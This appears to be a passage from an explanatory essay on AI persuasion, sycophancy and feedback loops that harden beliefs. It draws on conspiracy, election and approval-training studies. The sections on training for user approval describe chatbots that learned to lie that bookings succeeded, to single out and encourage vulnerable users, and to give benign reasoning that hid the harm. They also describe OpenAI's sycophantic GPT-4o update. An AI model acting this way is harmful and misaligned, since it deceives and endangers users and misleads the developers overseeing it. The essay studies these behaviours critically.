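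The second experiment replaced the conversation with a single message tailored to the person's belief. The message had about 79% of the conversation's effect, with a plausible range from 58% to 101%. A system can therefore weaken a conspiracy belief without a long relationship with the person or a plan that spans many conversations.

Hackenburg and colleagues also found that factual claims matter, but across groups of human and AI persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Their AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and were more persuasive than champion debaters. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and message length, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

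By contrast, Costello, Pennycook and Rand halved the length of the AI's replies and cut its claims by about a third without a measurable loss of persuasion. Their experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, however, so it may have missed a moderate one. The number of claims also cannot by itself explain why the accuracy instruction worked, because conversations averaged 12.6 substantive, checkable claims in Study 2 and 12.0 in Study 3, across promotion and debunking. One possible explanation is that a false theory has fewer convincing true facts in its favour.

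### How long the effects last

In the original debunking experiments, published in 2024, the reduction in belief changed little over two months. Persuasion on political issues has faded faster. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect on British adults remained after one month. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) tested arguments in favour of immigration, and about 57% of the chatbot's effect remained after five weeks. A video of a human advocate was about as persuasive as the chatbot, both at first and five weeks later.

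Hackenburg and colleagues had the longest follow-up, contacting people again after five to ten months. By then the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. If the change in attitudes kept shrinking by about 60% every month, almost none of it would remain after ten months. But 14% of the AI's effect remained, which suggests that most of the fading happens early and that a small part of the change can last much longer.

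A system that needed people to keep a political opinion would therefore have to repeat its arguments. This need for repetition would favour one direction of influence only if changes in the two directions faded at different rates. These experiments can't show whether that happens with conspiracy theories, because Costello and colleagues corrected the promoted beliefs immediately. The effect of debunking was still present after two months, but there is no matching result for promotion.

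*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) suggests that shifts in moral views may also last longer in one direction than the other. Some people talked to a chatbot that favoured moral rules and duties, and others to one that favoured whatever has the best overall consequences. After two weeks, the shift towards rules had partly faded (P = 0.017), while the shift towards consequences had not changed significantly (P = 0.116). This is weak evidence of a real difference, because each group had only about 60 people and the analysis was exploratory.

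Correcting a belief also does not teach people to recognise the next false claim. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026), 67 people judged whether news items were real or fake over a month. Discussing an item with an AI improved their accuracy by 21%, but their accuracy on new items without help was 15.3% lower in week 4 than at the start. If the decline came from relying on the AI, repeated debunking could leave people easier to mislead when they judge alone. The study was small, and people may also have put in less effort as the weeks passed.

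### Candidates on the left and right

Election experiments also let researchers compare directions, because they can tell the same chatbot to support either candidate. Lin and colleagues did this with 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election, and with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before elections in 2025. The table shows how far people moved towards the candidate the chatbot supported, on a 100-point scale. The American figures, which come from 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*, cover only people likely to vote for the other candidate.

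| Election | Towards the left-wing or centrist candidate | Towards the right-wing candidate |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.9 (Harris) | 1.51 (Trump) |
| Canada | 4.55 (Carney) | 5.15 (Poilievre) |
| Poland | 5.24 (Trzaskowski) | 5.17 (Nawrocki) |

The effects were almost equal in Canada and Poland, so people did not generally move more easily to the left or right. The American gap is larger, but it comes from comparing different people, as in the ballot experiment. Trump's supporters may have been easier to move than Harris's, or the chatbot may have had a better case for Harris. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the research, notes that the American effects were strongest when the chatbot supported a candidate the person initially opposed.

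When Lin and colleagues asked all the American participants how they would vote, the gap was smaller. The pro-Harris chatbot raised the share intending to vote for Harris by 2.1 percentage points, and the pro-Trump chatbot raised Trump's share by 1.4. The difference could easily be due to chance, since a rough test gives a P value of about 0.26.

The American results on persistence conflict, so they do not establish that support for one candidate lasts longer than support for the other. More than a month later, people who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot were still 3.0 points more likely to intend to vote for Harris than those who had talked to the pro-Trump one. There was no corresponding difference in intentions to vote for Trump. But when Lin and colleagues estimated how much of each person's immediate change remained, they found that more remained for voting for Trump (63%) than for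 voting for Harris (50%).

Removing factual arguments weakened persuasion for both sides and made the Polish results less balanced. The chatbot then moved people 1.9 points towards Trzaskowski but had no detectable effect for Nawrocki. It even moved Nawrocki's own supporters 3.3 points towards his opponent. In Canada, it still moved people about 2 points towards Carney and 2.5 towards Poilievre. Persuasion can therefore be easier in one direction when a chatbot has to argue differently, even if the full arguments work equally well for both candidates.

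Models that supported right-wing candidates also made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, according to Nature Asia (2025). Nature Asia quotes the commentary's warning that AI can spread "uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful". Telling a model to be accurate therefore may not make its arguments equally accurate for both sides.

Strictly enforcing accuracy could create a different asymmetry, by removing more of one candidate's arguments than the other's. Whether that would be fair depends partly on the fact-checker. Lin and colleagues used an AI model to score accuracy, and in one of their examples it gave 0 out of 100 to a passage praising Harris's transparency, mainly because the passage was subjective and one-sided. A developer who used such scores to block inaccurate claims could also block opinions, and so make persuasion harder in one political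 direction for reasons that have little to do with truth.

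## Chatbots rewarded for approval, and feedback loops that harden beliefs

In the conspiracy experiments, researchers told each chatbot which side to argue. When a chatbot is trained on its users' approval, that approval shapes what it argues. Users may approve most of whatever supports their existing views, which may be why the model that promoted conspiracy theories got higher ratings. A chatbot trained on approval may therefore move users most easily towards what they already believe.

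### How approval becomes a reward

Developers usually teach a chatbot to imitate good answers and then improve it with reinforcement learning. The chatbot writes replies, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated replies more likely. Part of the score often comes from a reward model, a second model that learns from people's choices between pairs of replies. In the standard version, the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B is

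1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the scores of the two replies. If people choose the more agreeable reply 55% of the time, the reward model learns to score it 0.2 higher. A chatbot that maximises the score will then choose the agreeable reply whenever the two are otherwise equal. A feed magnifies a small difference in click rates in the same way.

Agreement is also easy to produce. The chatbot doesn't have to present evidence, because the user already holds the belief, and the approval comes within the same conversation.

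*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that user approval was a misleading signal for developing Meta's chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries and flattery are common, so a model trained to predict thumbs-up learned to favour flattery. Users also tended not to reward clarifying questions, so the model favoured long answers over asking what the user meant. The developers therefore stopped using these predictions as a direct reward and used them only to help select training examples. They still chose between chatbots by comparing users' engagement over seven days, a longer period than a single reply.

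### Learning to manipulate simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what training on user approval does to a chatbot. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that already had safety training, and used other language models to simulate users and rate its replies. After each round of conversations, they trained the chatbot towards its best-rated replies and away from its worst-rated ones.

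| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage the wish and leave out the consequences |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing that the booking had failed | To say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky act | The pleasant experience that followed the act | To leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
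| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly with even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. It also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

The chatbot replied only once in each therapy and political conversation, so it could not have been planning for later replies. In the risky-advice setting it had a reason to plan one step ahead, because its first reply affected what the user did and therefore how the user rated the next reply. Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten steps, but the training was unstable and did not produce significantly more harm. They attribute this to a weak training method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective.

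### When some people are cheaper to influence than others

At first, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by dividing users into two groups. Vulnerable users, who were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, rewarded it for supporting their harmful wishes, while independent users did not. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information and encourage their harmful wishes, while behaving properly with nearly everyone else. This also happened when the background information did not say that these users were gullible.

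Influence can therefore be easier with some people, as well as in some directions. A simple calculation shows why being a small minority does not protect vulnerable users. Suppose a harmful reply earns the chatbot one extra point from a vulnerable user and loses it one point with anyone else. Among 10,000 users, 200 of them vulnerable, giving everyone the harmful reply would lose 9,600 points. But if the chatbot can identify 90% of the vulnerable users and misidentifies only 1% of the others as vulnerable, it gains 180 points and loses 98. If it misidentifies 2% of the others, it loses 196, and targeting lowers its total score. The result therefore depends on how accurately the chatbot can identify vulnerable users, as well as on how many there are.

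Later studies also found that chatbots adapt to information about a user. Researchers at Penn State found that models mirrored a user's political views more when they could accurately infer those views from the conversation. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) trained models on simulated preferences paired with the user's party. Afterwards, Mistral-7B gave Democrats and Republicans different answers to 19–24% of new questions, while Qwen2.5-1.5B did so for 3–4%. Each model was trained only once, so the gap between them could partly be chance.

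### Safeguards that helped, failed or hid the problem

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these examples made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. They did improve the chatbot's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, which could have convinced a developer that the problem was solved. The tests also did not detect the targeted manipulation, since a chatbot that had learned to exploit 2% of users scored no worse than the original.

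They then had another language model review the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often reduced the harm, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot instead learned to discourage users from travelling, which the filter was less likely to catch. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

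When the chatbot wrote out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user. A developer who read only the reasoning might conclude that the chatbot was trying to help.

No real people took part in these experiments. Williams and colleagues argue that this matters less than it seems, because the results would hold even if only a small fraction of real users rewarded harmful replies. But they chose settings where they expected manipulation, so the results show that approval training can produce it, but not how often it does.

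### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

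The chatbot flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI considered this a possible danger to mental health as well as an annoyance. On Sunday 27 April it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the problem, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's tests before the release had not caught the problem. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but none of the tests the company used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. It gave more weight to a trial with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new version. That trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and usage. The same kind of rating had helped train the model, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would probably do well in the trial.

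In this episode, OpenAI rewarded a chatbot for user approval and concluded that this probably contributed to sycophancy. How much the ratings contributed is unclear, because OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and several changes happened at once. The episode also includes no measurement of whether users' beliefs changed.

OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had relied too much on short-term feedback, and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This could discourage flattery that people soon tire of. But Carroll and colleagues showed that a longer horizon also lets a system benefit from changing what satisfies its users.

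### Whether agreeable chatbots make people more extreme

The strongest evidence that sycophantic chatbots can harden beliefs comes from *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025), which reports three experiments with 3,285 people. In the first, 1,083 people talked to GPT-4o, according to *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026). Some discussed gun control with a chatbot told to affirm their views, and others with one told to question them or one given no special instructions. A control group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and added abortion, immigration and healthcare.

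The affirming chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while the questioning chatbots made them less so. People preferred the affirming chatbots and considered them unbiased, but saw the questioning ones as highly biased. The third experiment separated facts from validation. Attitudes changed mainly because of one-sided facts, while people's enjoyment came mainly from validation.

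Similar results hold for personal conflicts. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In three experiments with 2,405 people, one conversation with a sycophantic model made participants more convinced that they were right. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) reports that participants also became less empathetic, yet preferred the sycophantic models.

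Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, point out that Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic AI with one designed to avoid sycophancy, rather than with no AI. Part of the difference could therefore come from the non-sycophantic AI making people less sure of themselves. They also note that Rathje and colleagues found no effect from chatbots without special instructions.

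Conlon and Schwardmann's own experiment included a group without a chatbot. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, whether to support a policy and how much to give to a stranger. People said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or first talked to a chatbot for up to four minutes. About 62% of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised supported the person's initial leaning. But the conversation moved people who had leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82.3% expected the conversation to move them further apart.

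A chatbot told to make people feel confident in their leanings raised even more arguments supporting them. It reduced polarisation less than the ordinary chatbot did, but it did not leave people significantly more polarised than having no chatbot (P = 0.34). After talking to the ordinary chatbot, people were more confident in their decisions even though their choices had become less polarised. Greater certainty and greater extremity are therefore separate effects that need separate evidence.

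A chatbot that mostly agrees with someone can still moderate their belief if its opposing arguments are new to them. Suppose a person starts undecided and thinks of three arguments for an option, each multiplying the odds that it is right by 1.5. Their belief rises from 50% to 77%. The chatbot then repeats those three arguments and adds two against, each dividing the odds by 1.5. Three of its five arguments agree with the person, but their belief should fall to 60% because only the opposing arguments are new. If they mistakenly count the repeated arguments as new evidence, their belief rises to 84% instead.

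The results may differ partly because people discussing gun control have probably already heard the main arguments against their view, whereas someone facing an unfamiliar investment problem may not have. No experiment has tested this explanation directly.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, also found little difference in how often people changed their minds. They assigned each of 200 people to one of four versions of the same chatbot to discuss content moderation, a four-day working week and single-use plastics. In a separate test, simulated users repeatedly pressed each version to accept a wrong answer.

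| Version | Correct after repeated pressure | Discussions after which opinion changed | Opinion became stronger | Confidence fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told to put accuracy first | 81.9% | 36.1% | 19.0% | 13.9% |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | 37.7% | 28.3% | 3.6% |
| Told to be supportive | 44.7% | 35.7% | 28.0% | 7.0% |
| Told to agree | 8.7% | 38.9% | 26.4% | 9.7% |

With about 150 discussions per version, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 10 percentage points in how often opinions changed. Participants were more likely to lose confidence after talking to the accurate version than the ordinary one, but confidence fell in only a minority of discussions with each version. Across the whole study, confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, and the average change did not differ significantly between versions.

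On five-point scales, people rated the accurate version 0.64 points lower for satisfaction and 0.52 points lower for trust than the ordinary chatbot. The instructions changed its tone as well as how often it agreed, so its tone may have caused the lower ratings.

However, neither sycophantic version received significantly better ratings than the ordinary one. Conlon and Schwardmann likewise found that people considered a more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. They also tested 54 other models from eight companies and saw no clear trend towards more sycophancy. Real users therefore seem to reward a chatbot for agreeing with them instead of challenging them, but, unlike Williams and colleagues' simulated users, they do not reward extreme agreement on average. These averages are less reassuring about a vulnerable minority, whose ratings would hardly affect them.

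### Repeated agreement

These experiments lasted minutes, and beliefs might harden more over many conversations. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a theoretical model in which a chatbot affirms a user's hunch, the user returns with a bolder version, and the chatbot affirms that too. In the model, even a user who updates their beliefs perfectly by the rules of probability can spiral into a false belief.

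In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) tested a related idea with 557 people who tried to discover a hidden rule. Some received feedback confirming their guesses, some received feedback contradicting them, and others talked to an ordinary chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann read the results as evidence that AI use may strengthen confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new information as support for what one already believes.

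The longest experiment lasted three weeks and concerned relationships. It was one of five studies, with 3,075 people in total, that Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues ran for *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. They found that sycophantic AI changed how people approached their closest relationships. If people then talk less to friends who would disagree with them, they could lose a source of correction, but the studies did not test whether political or factual beliefs became more extreme.

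### The lock-in hypothesis

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, extend the concern to whole populations. They propose that AI systems learn people's beliefs, repeat them to people with added authority, and then learn the strengthened beliefs. They hypothesize that the population eventually converges on false beliefs that opposing evidence can hardly change. Nobody has to intend this result, whereas in Carroll and colleagues' example of initial reward, the assistant preserved a person's original wants because its objective required it.

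The hypothesis depends on three things. First, companies must train chatbots on users' reactions, which OpenAI and Meta have confirmed they do. Second, chatbots must be able to change what people believe. They can, although experiments have had conflicting results on when a chatbot's agreement makes people's views more extreme. Third, a belief must pass from a chatbot to its users, into the training of the next version, and back to the users. No experiment has tracked a belief through this whole loop.

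The formal model has one AI and N − 1 people, who all try to estimate the same unknown number. In each round, everyone makes a new measurement with some random error. The AI combines its own evidence with the people's beliefs, and each person combines their own evidence with the AI's belief. The people do not realise that the AI's belief already contains theirs, so they count their own evidence twice. The AI then learns from their updated beliefs.

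Let p be the certainty that an agent's own measurements justify, and q the certainty the agent actually has. Then

q_AI(t + 1) = p(t + 1) + (N − 1)λ₁ q_person(t)

q_person(t + 1) = p(t + 1) + λ₂ q_AI(t),

where λ₁ is the AI's trust in each person and λ₂ is each person's trust in the AI. A value of 1 means as much trust as in one's own evidence. Every two rounds, certainty goes once around the loop and is multiplied by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this product is below 1, the double counting fades and everyone converges on the truth. If it is above 1, the borrowed certainty grows exponentially while real evidence accumulates only steadily, so later measurements have almost no influence.

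With 100 people and both trust levels at 0.09, the product is 0.81 and the group finds the truth. With both at 0.11, the product is 1.21. After 100 rounds, the loop has multiplied the earliest certainty by about 14,000, while each person's evidence has grown only 100-fold.

Qiu and colleagues prove that the group then has no chance of converging on the exact truth, but their model counts a belief as false if it is wrong by any amount. In the example with trust at 0.11, direct calculation shows that the typical final error is only about 3% of the error in one person's single measurement, because the early errors of 100 people mostly cancel out. The danger is greater when early evidence misleads everybody in the same way, as the first reports about a new disease might, because the loop could then preserve the mistake after better evidence arrived.

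The threshold also depends on how the AI combines people's beliefs. If the AI added up the certainty of a million users, trust levels just above 0.001 would be enough for lock-in. If it instead treated all of them together as no more certain than one person, λ₁ would be one-millionth, and lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than their own evidence. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust in each individual tends to fall as a group grows.

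In this model, no direction is easier than another, and the group is as likely to settle above the truth as below it. The loop makes any established belief harder to move because people become too certain to respond to new evidence. This happens without a backfire effect, for which the human evidence is weak.

### Simulated believers and real conversations

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano, which discussed questions from an online debating forum. Another copy played an expert who reported a summary of everyone's beliefs back to the group. On all four topics, the group converged near one end of the opinion scale. On the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, beliefs started out divided and were almost identical after 200 rounds.

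The believers and the expert were all the same model, so they may have converged because they shared its tendencies. The simulation also gave them no new evidence, so it could not test whether such evidence would change their beliefs. Several of the topics, such as whether Ginsburg failed her own ideals, are matters of judgement with no agreed answer, so convergence on them does not prove that the believers came to believe something false.

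The evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a collection of conversations with GPT models by 167,062 people over a year. After removing many repeated messages, Qiu and colleagues extracted about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. They measured the diversity of the concepts in people's messages as

D = 1 − log(average of |T| / |T_uv|) / log |T|,

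where |T| is the size of the whole tree and |T_uv| is the size of the smallest branch that contains two randomly chosen concepts, u and v. D is 1 if the concepts are unrelated and 0 if they are identical. If every pair met on a branch with 1% of a tree of this size, D would be about 0.70.

They focused on concepts related to morality, politics or religion. Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5-turbo users. If using a chatbot generally narrowed people's ideas, diversity should have fallen in both groups.

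The second test looked for a change when the site switched to a new version of a model. The paper's abstract describes "sudden but sustained drops", but the method tests whether the trend bends downwards at the switch, which can happen without a sudden drop. On the main measure, the trend bent downwards at all three switches. Other measures showed the same bend for two of the switches but gave mixed results for the third. When Qiu and colleagues followed the most active 1% of users, all six estimates pointed towards less diversity, but only two were statistically significant, and the main one was not (P = 0.07).

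### Why less diversity need not mean false beliefs

A drop in the diversity of concepts is weak evidence that people agree. If a thousand people stopped discussing many subjects and talked only about immigration, diversity would fall even if half supported it and half opposed it. Diversity can also fall because people have learned something true. To demonstrate lock-in, a study would have to show that people's beliefs had become less accurate and that they responded less to good evidence against them. WildChat records what people wrote to a chatbot, which may not express their beliefs. A message may be a question, a school assignment or a request to argue for a view the writer rejects.

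Other changes could also explain the bends in the trends. A new version may attract different users or be better at certain tasks, or a major news event may narrow what people ask about. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people may have moved some kinds of work from one model to another, although they doubt that this explains the differences in moral and political concepts. Following the same users reduces the effect of changes in who uses the model, but those users' needs can still change. The method assumes that everything except the model version changes smoothly, which is a strong assumption with only three version switches.

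Even if new versions did narrow what people wrote, the cause could be a change in how the chatbot writes or which requests it refuses, rather than anything it learned from earlier users. A company could test for the feedback loop by training one version on feedback from people who had used its chatbot and another on feedback from people who had not, then randomly assigning new users to the two versions. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and recommend randomised experiments, which AI companies are best placed to run.

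User feedback might also drive beliefs apart. Törnberg and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose the chatbot Grok, while Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. They then trained pairs of identical models on simulated feedback, one from an audience that was 90% Democratic and the other from an audience that was 90% Republican. Afterwards, the two models in each pair gave different answers to between 12% and 41% of new questions on which the parties disagree, depending on the type of model. On average, the differences matched the audiences' politics.

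With less intensive training, the models differed on only 3–4% of the questions, and real audiences are probably less divided than 90 to 10. Some of the differences may also come from randomness in training. But this loop depends on fewer assumptions about people than Qiu and colleagues' loop. It can work without anyone changing their mind, as long as people choose a chatbot they find congenial and approve of answers they like. Each group would then hear its own views repeated, while the diversity of views across the population could stay the same or grow.

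The two hypotheses also make it hard to choose a remedy. When Törnberg and colleagues trained both models on feedback from the whole population, the share of questions on which the models differed fell from 31.9% to 3.8% in a small test. Pooling feedback this way could keep chatbots from drifting apart politically. But if many companies did it, everyone would be learning from systems trained on the same beliefs, which produces lock-in in Qiu and colleagues' model when trust is high enough.
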